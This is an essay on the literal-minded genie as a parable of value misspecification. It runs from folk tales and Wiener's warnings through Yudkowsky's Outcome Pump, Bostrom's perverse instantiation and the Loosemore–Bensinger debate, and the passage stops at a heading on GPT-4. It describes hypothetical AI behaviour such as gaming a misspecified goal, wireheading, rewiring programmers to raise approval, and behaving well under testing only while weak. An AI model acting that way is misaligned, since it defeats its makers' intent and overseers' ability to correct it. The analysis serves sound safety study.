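# The literal-minded genie as a parable of value misspecification

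## Where does the literal-minded genie come from, and who first applied it to machines?

The literal-minded genie is a figure from folklore that writers on artificial intelligence use to explain how a powerful machine could carry out its orders exactly and still do harm. The genie grants a wish exactly as worded, regardless of what the wisher wants. The usual example is W. W. Jacobs's short story *The Monkey's Paw* (1902), in which an English father uses a talisman to wish for £200. His son is then killed by machinery at the factory where he works, and the company offers the family £200 in compensation.

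The father got the sum he named, but his wish left out a condition so obvious that he never thought to state it. AI researchers call the corresponding fault value misspecification, which means giving a system an objective that leaves out or distorts what its makers or users care about. An objective, or utility function, is the rule a system uses to rank outcomes and choose between actions. A literal-minded wish-granter is an agent or device that satisfies the words or formal terms of a request and ignores the intention behind them. If its objective is misspecified, nothing later in the process will correct the error.

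The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was applying folk tales about wishes to computers by 1949, though someone may have done so before him. Later writers used other stories. The computer scientist Stuart Russell prefers King Midas, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replaced the genie with an imaginary machine called the Outcome Pump. The folk tales are older and stranger than these versions, and most of them are about something else.

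### The sausage on the nose

The Aarne-Thompson-Uther index, which folklorists use to sort tales by plot, lists stories of foolish wishes as type 750A. *Foolish Wishes* (Ashliman, 2002) collects tales of this type and some related ones, from India to England. In the most common plot, a supernatural visitor gives a poor couple three wishes. They waste the first on a trifle and the second in a quarrel, and they need the third to undo the second.

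In the Swedish version, "The Sausage", a woman lends her brewing pan to a grand lady and gets three wishes in return. She plans to wait for her husband before wishing, and hopes for a big farm and a box of money. But she has only sour milk and crusts for his supper, and she sighs that she wishes she had the fine sausage she saw at the neighbour's. It appears on the table. When her husband comes home and hears that she has used a wish that could have brought them anything, he shouts that he wishes the sausage were sticking to her nose. It sticks, and they can't pull it off. They could still use the last wish to ask for the farm, but she would be left with the sausage on her nose, so he wishes it gone. It vanishes, and they dance around the room, though they are as poor as they were that morning.

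Charles Perrault's "The Ridiculous Wishes", from the 1690s, has the same plot and shows more clearly what the character gives up with the last wish. Jupiter grants a woodcutter three wishes. Sitting by the fire, the woodcutter casually wishes for a black pudding and gets one, then loses his temper and wishes it onto his wife's nose. He is about to wish to be king when he pictures his queen with a yard of pudding hanging from her face. He lets her decide. She would rather be a peasant with her own nose, so he gives up the kingdom and uses the third wish to remove the pudding.

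The version in the *1001 Nights* is bawdier, and unlike the sausage stories it includes a wish whose wording doesn't match what the wisher intends. A man learns on the Night of Power that heaven will grant him three prayers. At his wife's suggestion he prays for a larger penis and gets one so large that he can neither sit nor stand. He wants it smaller, but he prays God to rid him of "this thing", and it disappears altogether. The third prayer restores it as it was. This prayer works because he can refer to an earlier state instead of describing what he wants from scratch.

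All three couples suffer little because they see the damage as soon as it happens and have a wish left to repair it.

None of the tellers draws a lesson about careful wording. The husband in the *1001 Nights* blames his wife's advice, and the narrator agrees with him. Jupiter comes to show the woodcutter how unfair his complaints against the gods were. "Loppi and Lappi", an Estonian version in Ashliman's collection, has almost the same plot as the Swedish tale and ends with a warning that people who don't seize unexpected luck will lose it forever. The reading of these stories as lessons in specifying a request properly came later, and is largely Wiener's.

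### Who is at fault when a wish goes wrong

The modern image of the genie combines a foolish wisher, a hostile granter and a granter indifferent to what the wisher meant. These three figures mostly appear separately in the old stories.

Ashliman includes a tale from the *Panchatantra*, the Indian collection of fables, in which the wisher's own folly is almost entirely to blame. A tree spirit offers a weaver anything he likes. His friend the barber recommends a kingdom, but his wife recommends a second head and another pair of arms so that he can weave two pieces of cloth at once. The weaver takes her advice, and the spirit grants the wish. The townspeople take him for a demon and beat him to death. The weaver had considered his wish and asked for what he meant to ask for, but he was wrong about what would follow. The spirit neither cheated nor misunderstood him.

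The sausage stories are less pure than that. Jupiter promises to grant the first three wishes the woodcutter utters, then counts a remark about supper and an insult to his wife among them. A human servant would have known that neither was an order. The granters are therefore somewhat literal-minded, even though they mean well. Jupiter tells the woodcutter to think carefully first, and the lady who visits Loppi and Lappi gives them three days to think.

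A hostile genie poses a different problem from a literal-minded one. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener retells "The Fisherman and the Jinni" from the *1001 Nights*. A fisherman nets a jar closed with the seal of Solomon and opens it. The jinni inside had at first planned to reward whoever freed him, but over the ages he decided to kill the man instead. The fisherman flatters him into showing how so great a being could fit into so small a jar, then puts the lid back on. Nobody makes a wish in Wiener's retelling, so better wording could not have helped the fisherman.

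Aladdin's lamp, probably the first example most people think of, plays a small part in Wiener's writing. He uses the Slave of the Lamp to illustrate servility, describing the subordinate a certain kind of boss dreams of, who wants no day off and never gives his master even a questioning glance. Wiener does not use the lamp as an example of a misread wish.

The broom in Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is the best example of a servant that is indifferent rather than malicious. A sorcerer tells his apprentice to fill the water barrel, and the boy uses a half-remembered spell to make a broom fetch the water. The barrel fills, but the broom keeps going, and the boy cannot recall the words that stop it. In Wiener's retelling, in the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), the boy breaks the broom over his knee and both halves go on fetching water. He wanted a full barrel but ordered the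 broom to fetch water, and the difference mattered only once the barrel was full.

Wiener treats the monkey's paw as the model of literal-mindedness. The wish for £200 fits that reading, but the rest of Jacobs's set-up fits less well. In Wiener's account, an Indian holy man enchanted the paw to prove the folly of defying fate, and gave it three wishes for each of three owners. The first owner used his last wish to ask for death. The second, a sergeant-major, will not speak of what happened to him. The third wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He then wishes his son back, and uses the last wish to send away the ghost that knocks at the door.

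That record looks deliberate. A granter that cared only about delivering £200 would have no reason to prefer a fatal accident to a legacy from a distant cousin, and across three owners we would expect a wish or two to turn out well by luck. The paw is closer to the jinni than to the broom. This weakens the story as a parable about machines, since engineers don't usually build machines to punish their users. The father's wish shows that a request can leave the son out, but we need a separate argument to show that an indifferent process would go on to kill him.

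### Wiener's first uses of the tales

*The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949) is an essay about computers and automatic factories that *The New York Times* commissioned. The newspaper's Sunday editor disliked the first draft and asked for a second. The editors then wanted to combine the two, but Wiener was travelling in Mexico and dropped the project. A scholar found the second draft in the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in December 2012, and the reporter John Markoff published excerpts in the *Times* the following year.

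In 1949, Wiener told his readers that machines will do what people ask of them, not what people ought to ask, and he illustrated this with the monkey's paw. He used the genie for a different worry, that machines that learn from experience might not obey. Every degree of independence in a machine, he wrote, is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", and the genie will not go willingly back into the bottle.

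Wiener kept pairing the two tales for some years. The radio archivist Marcos Sueiro Bal notes that he closed a 1950 lecture at the New York Academy of Medicine with the monkey's paw. That same year, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950) brought the tales to a wide public, and its revised edition of 1954 uses them to classify game-playing machines. Machines of the "Monkey's Paw type" cannot learn and are completely literal-minded. Those of the "Bottled Djinnee" type learn and make decisions based on what they have learned, and they are not obliged to decide as their makers would have.

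In that chapter he complains that Americans have plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", by which he means the ability to decide what their purposes are before pursuing them. He extends the warning beyond hardware to armies, corporations and government bureaus, which use human beings as cogs. People who hand decisions to such bodies without asking the right questions, he says, run the same risk as the father with the paw.

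### The argument of 1960

Wiener made the full argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) begins by rejecting the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, so that they can always step in and change its course.

His evidence against it was a program that played checkers. Programs of the simplest sort give each legal move a score by adding up features of the resulting position, each multiplied by a weight:

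score = w₁ × (pieces gained or lost) + w₂ × (mobility) + w₃ × (command of the board) + …

The program plays the move with the highest score. Between games, a learning program also reviews the record of past play, works out which weights correspond best to winning rather than losing, and uses them in later games. Wiener reports that after ten to twenty hours of this, such programs could beat the people who had programmed them. No human had chosen the final weights, and the tactics could surprise everybody, but the rules of checkers still defined what counted as a win.

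Machines act faster than people can follow, so people may understand what a machine was doing only after it has finished. Although they can in principle always criticise and correct it, their criticism may come too late to matter, like the reaction of a driver whose car has already hit the wall.

An off switch does not solve this problem, because somebody has to know when to press it. Wiener compares the overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no feedback about the position of his limbs. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. He could stop the line at any time, but he may go bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

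Wiener also thought it likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to train it would leave no one alive to program it. It would have to train on war games, which need rules that define victory. If those rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may produce a policy that secures "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival. More training would not help, because training fits the policy to the points.

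Wiener concludes from these cases that when two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it, one should expect unsatisfactory results. If one of them is a machine that acts so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before it finishes, he warns, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

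The conclusion needs both premises. If people could state their purpose completely, the machine's speed would do no harm. An incomplete statement would be only a nuisance if they could watch the machine and interrupt it to make corrections, as the Swedish couple used their third wish to fix the sausage, but Wiener's machine acts too fast for that.

The stories Wiener cites in support don't all fit equally well. The tale of the apprentice and his broom fits closely, down to the missing stop command. But Wiener also lists the fisherman's jinni among tales that assume "the agencies of magic are literal-minded", and in the next sentence he describes the genie as vowed to the fisherman's destruction. That jinni is dangerous because he has sworn to kill his rescuer, not because he takes anyone's words too literally. The distinction matters in practice because a better order, or the word that stops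 the broom, would have helped the apprentice, whereas the fisherman needed to get the jinni back into the jar.

### "A machine is not a genie"

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist whose checkers program was Wiener's main example, answered him in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are either ones the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones the machine derived from the programmer's rules.

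Samuel's reply is a fair answer to the story of the fisherman, and Wiener had invited it by putting a murderous jinni on his list. But it doesn't answer the story of the broom, because a machine that acts only on the intentions specified for it is a literal-minded wish-granter. The excess bottles result from what Samuel calls subsidiary intentions. The owner specified productivity, and by following rules to achieve it, the machine filled the warehouse with stock.

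Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind when he wrote *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. He accused the late Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. He preferred a 1952 paper in which Wiener had written that the dangers of the machine were only those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which in the genie story would put all the blame on the wisher.

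In Wiener's 1954 text, only machines that could not learn were literal-minded. In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, he says that learning machines are literal-minded too. This second claim is more important because it covers the machines people were going to build. The checkers program shows why he could make it, because learning changed how the program pursued a win but not what counted as a win, so a machine can find original methods and still be perfectly literal about its goal.

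Wiener words the point most carefully in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he writes that magic delivers what you ask for, "not what you should have asked for or what you ...". The phrase covers both the weaver, who asked for the wrong thing, and the apprentice, who failed to say what he meant. Wiener expects automation to be literal-minded in the same way. A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of victory. He doubts that the programmer will always remember to do so. Generals and missile makers have reasons not to dwell on the aftermath of a nuclear war, and he predicts that many people will ask for the £200 and forget to mention the son.

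The book also covers remedies more fully. Wiener observes that people ordinarily get what they want through feedback, comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back if it looks wrong. He would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could grab when he saw a tree coming. Failsafe devices, which make a machine break down in a harmless way, protect only against dangers that somebody has already recognised. A designer who builds the feedback into the machine must foresee every step, whereas a person in the loop can look ahead a little at a time.

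He thought that for some tasks, such as machine translation, nobody could write the criterion down. He saw no prospect that linguists would produce rules for a good translation exact enough to give to a machine. He proposed instead that an expert human translator act as critic and teach the machine by exercises, as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. The translation office would keep a linguist on staff whose judgment it could trust.

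## Why might no short wish be safe?

The father in *The Monkey's Paw* leaves his son out of his wish, but the story doesn't explain why a granter without malice would kill the boy. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a reason by replacing the granter with a device that has no mind. Yudkowsky was answering the Open-Source Wish Project, which hoped to pool people's ingenuity to write wishes without loopholes. The project assumed a genie that would twist any wording to torment the wisher, so its drafts read like contracts. Version 1.1 of its wish for immortality asks for a body that heals "three sigmas faster than the average" and never leaves its owner disabled for more than ten days in a row.

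Yudkowsky thinks wording the wish more carefully is the wrong approach. He sorts genies into three kinds: those you can safely tell to do what you should wish for, those for which no wish is safe however well you word it, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. On this view, a powerful genie is safe only if it shares your standards.

### The mother in the burning building

Suppose you use a wheelchair and a fire has trapped your elderly mother in a building. In your pocket is an Outcome Pump. It contains a time machine that lets events run, checks how they turned out, and may then reset time so they run again. You set the probability of a reset for each possible outcome. The pump can't break the laws of physics, and if you ask for something too unlikely, the time machine fails before it happens.

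The pump can't interpret English, so you use its 3D scanners and pattern-matching software to ask for your mother to be taken out of the building. You hold up a photo of her, have the software pick out her whole body, and make the reset probability fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. When you press Enter, the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, away from the centre at great speed.

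The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Any future in which you press it has a reset probability of nearly 1, so the pump should almost never produce a result that upsets you enough to press it. But the pump can also avoid a reset if a flaming beam falls out of the sky and crushes you as you reach for the button.

### How hard the pump pushes

The essay describes the pump in words, but its rule fits on one line. Let P(x) be the probability of outcome x without the device, and r(x) the probability that the device resets time when x occurs. On any one run, events end in x and stay there with probability P(x) × (1 − r(x)). After a reset the same odds apply again, so the final probability of x is

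P′(x) = P(x) × (1 − r(x)) ÷ the sum of P(y) × (1 − r(y)) over all outcomes y.

The divisor only makes the probabilities add up to 1. How likely one outcome is relative to another depends on how large 1 − r is for each.

Yudkowsky's example is a fair coin with a 99% reset probability for heads and 1% for tails. Heads gets 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and tails gets 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, which matches his stated odds of 99 to 1 in favour of tails. He also imagines a machine that pays out money, with a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. He writes that these settings tend to give you as much money as possible, but the result depends on the original odds. A $100 payout is only ten times likelier than a $10 payout to avoid a reset, so if the machine was originally a hundred times likelier to pay $10, it will still pay $10 ten times as often as $100.

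The same check can be run on the fire with some invented numbers. Say there is a 0.01 chance that a fireman carries your mother 30 metres from the centre, and a 0.0001 chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. Counting the fireman's 1 − r as one unit, the result depends on how much more the settings favour the longer distance:

| 1 − r for the explosion, compared with the rescue | Rescue: P × (1 − r) | Explosion: P × (1 − r) | Likelier of the two |
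|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times larger | 0.01 | 0.1 | Explosion, 10 to 1 |
| 10 times larger | 0.01 | 0.001 | Rescue, 10 to 1 |
| The same | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Rescue, 100 to 1 |

All three settings omit that you want your mother alive, but only the first is more likely to blow her up than to rescue her. So the danger depends on both what the wish omits and how hard the device optimises, and the essay's story implicitly assumes a very steep setting.

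The regret button also helps more than the story suggests. It removes the futures in which the building explodes and you press it, leaving only the explosions in which something stops you. If something would stop you one time in a thousand, the button makes the explosion a thousand times less likely relative to the rescue. In the first row of the table, the rescue would then be a hundred times more likely than the explosion. You would have to make the settings another thousand times steeper to restore the explosion's earlier odds, and the beam would now come with it. Wiener worried that an overseer would not know in time when to press the switch, whereas here you know at once but survive only in the futures where you had no reason to press the button.

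But turning the pump down makes a rescue less likely. Suppose there was a 0.98 chance that your mother would stay inside. If 1 − r is a hundred times larger for the rescue than for staying inside, the two are about equally likely, and she may well burn. Making the rescue a hundred times likelier than staying inside takes a factor of about 10,000. A good setting would therefore strongly favor outcomes in which she gets through the door, but give no extra weight to those in which she goes farther.

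A reader commenting under the essay proposed, roughly, that time should never reset if the woman in the burning building was more than 100 metres away after twenty minutes, and should otherwise reset with probability 0.999. The reader thought this would probably save her, because firemen rescue people from burning buildings far more often than buildings explode and throw people out. But if a rescue was very unlikely to begin with, she might jump to her death and somebody would carry her body away. The setting would produce one of the usual ways people end up outside a burning building, and some of those are fatal.

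Other commenters replied that P(x) is the chance physics gives an event, which may be very different from the chance a person would give it. If there is no fireman nearby when you press Enter, a rescue within five minutes may be so improbable that some freak accident is more likely. Nobody in the exchange could say which accident it would be. The reply seems right, but it makes the danger depend on asking for something that was already very unlikely.

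The steep setting is the main worry for machines, because a system built to find the highest-scoring plan ignores how often such plans occur in ordinary life. It would pass over a fireman's rescue for any plan that moved your mother further. Yudkowsky points out that a nuclear weapon would move her further than a gas main explosion, and that a still more powerful genie could throw her out of the Solar System.

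Some researchers have tried to make systems optimise less hard. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, discusses quantilization, which means picking at random among the actions that are good enough instead of taking the best one. If a large heap contains one rotten apple, a random pick is very likely to be fine, but a hard search for the highest-scoring apple may pick the rotten one. Someone still has to supply a set of actions that are mostly good. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also considers limiting optimisation, on the intuition that a system has to search harder to find a way of cheating its reward than to find the intended behaviour. It rejects a general limit because that would weaken the system's planning on every task, which is the same problem as the mother who stays inside.

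### Patching the wish

If you want to keep the steep setting, you can try to forbid the bad outcomes. But if you tell the pump to reset time whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume, your mother may instead fall out of a second-storey window and break her neck. Yudkowsky imagines the wish as the Open-Source Wish Project would have written it. This version defines "mother" and then starts a list of exclusions with no obvious end: the pump must not explode the building, crumble its walls so that it no longer has an outside, or wait until the fire is over for a rescue worker to bring out the body.

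People underestimate how long a safe wish must be because they never consider the plans they would hate. If someone asked you to get their mother out of a burning building, you might help or pretend not to hear, but you wouldn't think of blowing it up. As evidence of this blind spot, Yudkowsky cites some early biologists who expected selection for small populations to produce animals that held back from breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, mostly of immature females. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves.

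Patches also run out because a list of forbidden events would have to record in advance the result of every judgment you might make about an outcome, like a chess program with a stored move for every possible position. You object to the explosion because you foresee your mother's death and judge it to be bad. Your brain can make that judgment without a ready-made rule about gas mains.

Adding "alive" to the wish helps, but you also care whether she is burned and whether the rescue traumatises her. You would let the family dog die to save her, though you would rather not. You wouldn't sacrifice another person. Yudkowsky asks whether you would sacrifice a convicted murderer, or every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether it matters that she has only eighteen months to live. A wish that covers such cases has to include how much you value each thing relative to the others, and you can't tell beforehand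 which comparisons the genie's plan will depend on.

He concludes from this that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." Only a genie that shares all your criteria for judging outcomes is safe, and you don't need to tell it anything.

A genie could be safe enough without sharing all your preferences. It could differ from you on many close calls, because the errors that are hardest to avoid tend to matter least. One commenter imagines asking for a long life from a genie that must choose between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance. The genie could easily guess wrong about which you prefer, but you would hardly mind. You would mind a great deal if it turned you into a fungal colony, but that preference is easy to work out. The genie would still have to get an enormous number of these easy cases right, and a short wish doesn't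 list them.

### What complexity of value claims

The general claim behind the essay, called complexity of value, is that a full description of what humans care about is long and that no simple rule can replace it. Yudkowsky states it in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can calculate them, whereas a list of a million coin flips almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the list itself. For values, the output is every judgment you would make. The program that produces those judgments is finite because your brain is finite, but Yudkowsky argues that it is not short.

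His cases support this without proving it. The digits of pi also look patternless to someone who doesn't know the rule that generates them, and the failure of a few patches shows only that those descriptions were inadequate. Still, skeptics can ask anyone who thinks a short rule exists to state it, and then look for a version of the burning building case in which it fails.

High complexity does mean that a machine won't end up with human values by luck. If describing them takes n bits, a random string of n bits matches the description with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. At 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of ordinary text, this is less than one in 10³⁰. As another commenter pointed out, the argument from luck therefore holds even if values aren't especially complex. A machine won't arrive by chance at any goal that takes more than a few words to write down.

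A machine may still be able to learn values, because a description too long for anyone to write can be learnable from examples. Wiener relied on this when he proposed that an expert translator teach the machine. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 denying that the essay was ever about what a machine could understand.

### The Golem Genie

Someone might answer that moral philosophers have been working on the full wish for centuries, and that a good moral theory would cover the mother, the dog and the fugue in a few sentences. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) test that idea in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a chapter they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also worked.

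In one thought experiment, an unstoppably powerful genie announces that it will return in fifty years. When it does, you must give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone proposes. It is called a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

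A short wish may be unsafe because of two of the genie's properties. "Superpower" means that the genie can reshape reality and will use efficient methods that nobody expects. "Literalness" means that it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, and so violates what humans regard as common sense.

Muehlhauser and Helm then go through the theories, replacing the genie with a very powerful machine. A machine that maximises pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each looping one maximally pleasant experience. Defining pleasure by its mechanism in the human brain doesn't help, because the machine could alter people's brains so that they feel the greatest pleasure while lying still on the ground. A machine that minimises human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One that satisfies human desires would face conflicting desires, both between people and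 within the same person, and changing the desires might be easier than satisfying them. Rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics can also conflict, and they don't cover every case.

Muehlhauser and Helm present these examples as what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls intuition pumps. The examples show that several well-known theories would go badly if a machine with both properties enforced them. They don't show that every short theory would, and the two writers see promise in theories based on ideal preferences, roughly what people would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly. Their argument also assumes a machine with a utility function that assigns values to states of the world. They explicitly set aside the reinforcement learning agents of their day, whose only goal is to maximise expected reward.

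In 1984, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky raised a problem that Yudkowsky's essay mostly passes over. In his view, "Our goals themselves are ambiguous," although people like to think they know what they want and just can't express it clearly enough. If he is right, part of the full wish doesn't exist yet, so no description can include it, however careful.

### Bostrom's genie and its safeguards

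The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the genie a more technical meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it is one of four "castes" of advanced AI. *Superintelligence 15*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, describes them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly pursuing long-range objectives. A tool is software that doesn't pursue goals the way an agent does.

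Bostrom calls the genie's typical failure perverse instantiation, which means meeting a goal's stated criteria in a way that defeats the intention of the people who set it. In his best-known example, programmers tell an AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. The AI could instead paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin, as John Danaher explains in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) traces an earlier dispute over smiley faces, between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, back to 2006. Bostrom also describes wireheading, in which a system told to maximise a reward signal takes control of the signal itself.

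Bostrom also argues that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. *Superintelligence 12*, an earlier guide in the same series, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always become a little more certain by checking again, and it may keep using resources to do so. In the case of the mother in the fire, the pump with the sensible setting does nothing more once she is far enough away, because it only changes the odds of events that might have happened anyway. But an agent that chooses whatever action makes success most probable has no such stopping point, even if the wish says "far enough".

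Bostrom considers a genie that tries to follow your intentions instead of your exact words, which would eliminate the literalness if anyone could build it. *From Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes on his book, lists two others, a genie confined to a limited domain and one that refuses a command if it predicts a disaster. The refusing genie needs some standard of what counts as a disaster, so someone must still specify part of the full wish.

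He also considers a preview, in which the genie describes what it will do before doing it. This would have worked very well in the burning building, because anyone told that the plan was to blow up the gas main would have said no. Unlike the regret button, a preview comes before the damage. It works less well when the plan is large and the fault is subtle. *Superintelligence 15* points out that a genie would have to compress a long and complicated future into a short summary, so you would notice a fatal detail only if the genie mentioned it. The genie can ask about anything it knows you might object to, but if it is wrong about your values and doesn't know where, it won't know what to put in the summary.

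Approving each plan also takes time, which could make a supervised genie too slow to compete with machines that act without approval. The difference between a genie and a sovereign is also small, since a single command can be broad enough to keep a machine busy for years.

Even so, limited commands may be easier to make safe. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a machine that takes orders it can complete with bounded effort and resources, and that can question its user before and during the work. The machine must also recognise when a situation is ambiguous, the page adds, but the father's request for £200 would have looked perfectly clear.

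## If the machine understands the wish, why would it not do what was meant?

Anyone who hears a man ask for £200 knows that he doesn't want his son killed to get it. A machine clever enough to arrange the accident would presumably know this too, and several critics think the genie story fails for this reason. Defenders of the story reply that a machine can know what you meant and still have no reason to act on it.

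### The smiley faces

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised this objection in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined training a neural network to distinguish smiling human faces from frowning ones, then giving a superintelligent machine the goal of producing whatever the network classified as a smile. The network might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, and the machine could then fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied, in a passage that Loosemore quotes, that Yudkowsky was assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

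Hibbard's answer gives the machine a single set of concepts, but Yudkowsky describes a machine with two, one in the network that sets the goal and one in the rest of the system, which works out how to reach it. The rest of the system can distinguish a smiley face from a person and still predict that the network will accept the smiley face. Yudkowsky later added that even a million training examples might not put the boundary in the right place if none of them showed a microscopic smiley face. Excluding smiley faces wouldn't help much either, because the machine would then fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

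But why would anyone leave a crude face-sorter in charge of a system that understands happiness far better? In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker calls such scenarios "self-refuting". He argues that they require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe untested, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people want. He writes that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install, and that the same is true of working out what a speaker means in context.

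If the smiley faces conflict with nothing else the machine cares about, though, it has no conflicting goals to weigh. Pinker makes a similar point when he argues against the fear that clever machines will want to dominate people. He writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. That seems right, and it undercuts his reply to the genie story.

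His point about testing holds up better, because it doesn't depend on what the machine understands. Engineers develop technology in steps, and they would probably notice a machine fixated on smiley faces. But a test only shows what a machine does with the options it has at the time. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only in roughly the intended way, so it passes every test. Later it works out how to make the sponsor happy by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

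### Loosemore's nanny

The nanny in the title of Loosemore's paper comes from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who worried that a computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed something like this as the best route to universal happiness. He finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it has the same idea.

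Loosemore suggests adding checking code that compares the machine's goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had already called this an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that was supposed to consult its programmers first would rewire them without doing so.

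The two men seem to have different designs in mind. If approval is a score the machine tries to raise, rewiring the programmers is an efficient way to raise it. If the machine instead needs approval before every action, it must ask the programmers before rewiring them, and they will refuse. A machine with checking code therefore needn't end up rewiring anyone, though somebody still has to write the approval condition correctly and make sure the machine describes its plans honestly.

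Loosemore's main objection is that the nanny is incoherent. A capable machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong, since its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short. Suppose the programmers tell it that the dopamine drip results from such a mistake. Loosemore argues that the scenario works only if the machine replies "I don't care". It would then know that it was fallible but behave as if it weren't, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He expects such a machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

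This argument confuses a mistake about how to achieve a goal with a mistake in the goal itself. A machine that maximises pleasure should consider that the drip might produce less pleasure than it calculated, and it should take into account any evidence the programmers have of that. But their complaint is that they never wanted it to pursue pleasure regardless of the consequences. The machine can agree and carry on, because it has made no error by its own standard. It contradicts itself only if it was trying to do what they meant, which is the point in dispute.

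Loosemore is more convincing about architecture. He thinks the nanny belongs to a logical type of design, in which one module holds explicit goal statements and the rest of the machine works to satisfy them. He prefers swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. The same process produces both the system's beliefs and its motives, so a single sentence about pleasure can't easily override everything else the system has learned. In 2014 he could find no working general intelligence of the logical type, but he counted the roughly seven billion people alive as examples of the swarm type.

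People are an awkward example for Loosemore, though. They have learned that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. Unlike a programmer, natural selection never intended anything, but the case shows that a mind can have motives that respond to context and understand the process that shaped it without feeling any duty to serve that process. Loosemore's architecture gives much more reason to expect that a machine won't be single-minded than that it will side with its makers.

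### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Loosemore was already making this argument before his paper appeared, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered him in September 2013. Bensinger granted that a superintelligent genie would understand a wish, probably better than the wisher, but argued that it might know what was meant and not care. He thought people miss this possibility when a wish goes wrong, since they tend to assume that the genie was stupid, weak or malicious.

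Bensinger's genie cares a great deal about the objective in its code and pursues exactly that, but it disregards what the programmers were trying to express when they wrote the code. The slogan can therefore give the wrong impression that the genie is disobedient.

Bensinger argues that telling a machine to make paperclips "in the way I mean" doesn't solve the problem, because programmers have to write its objective before it can understand that phrase. He pictures them writing a seed, a fairly simple system that improves its own code until it becomes superintelligent. When they write the seed, they can't define the phrase themselves, and there is no superintelligence to ask for help. They could tell the seed to exchange its values for better ones when it is clever enough to recognise them, but that instruction is also code and needs criteria for what counts as better. If the criteria are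 slightly wrong, the resulting superintelligence may be able to explain the error in detail and still have no reason to fix it.

Bensinger also doubted that getting a machine to do what people mean is easier than giving it their values. To act on what a request means, a machine must grasp the speaker's unstated goals, so solving the first problem may require solving the second. Even a machine that understood its orders perfectly would have a dangerous amount of freedom in how it carried them out.

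This is a strong argument against relying on a hand-coded seed, but developers don't build language models that way. They first train a model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then train it to be helpful. By the time they try to shape its conduct, it already has many of the concepts that Bensinger's programmers couldn't write down. Developers still have to choose the training signal (the score or feedback that shapes the model), however much the model understands. But they can try to point to a concept the model already has instead of defining it in code.

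### Whether GPT-4 made the problem easier

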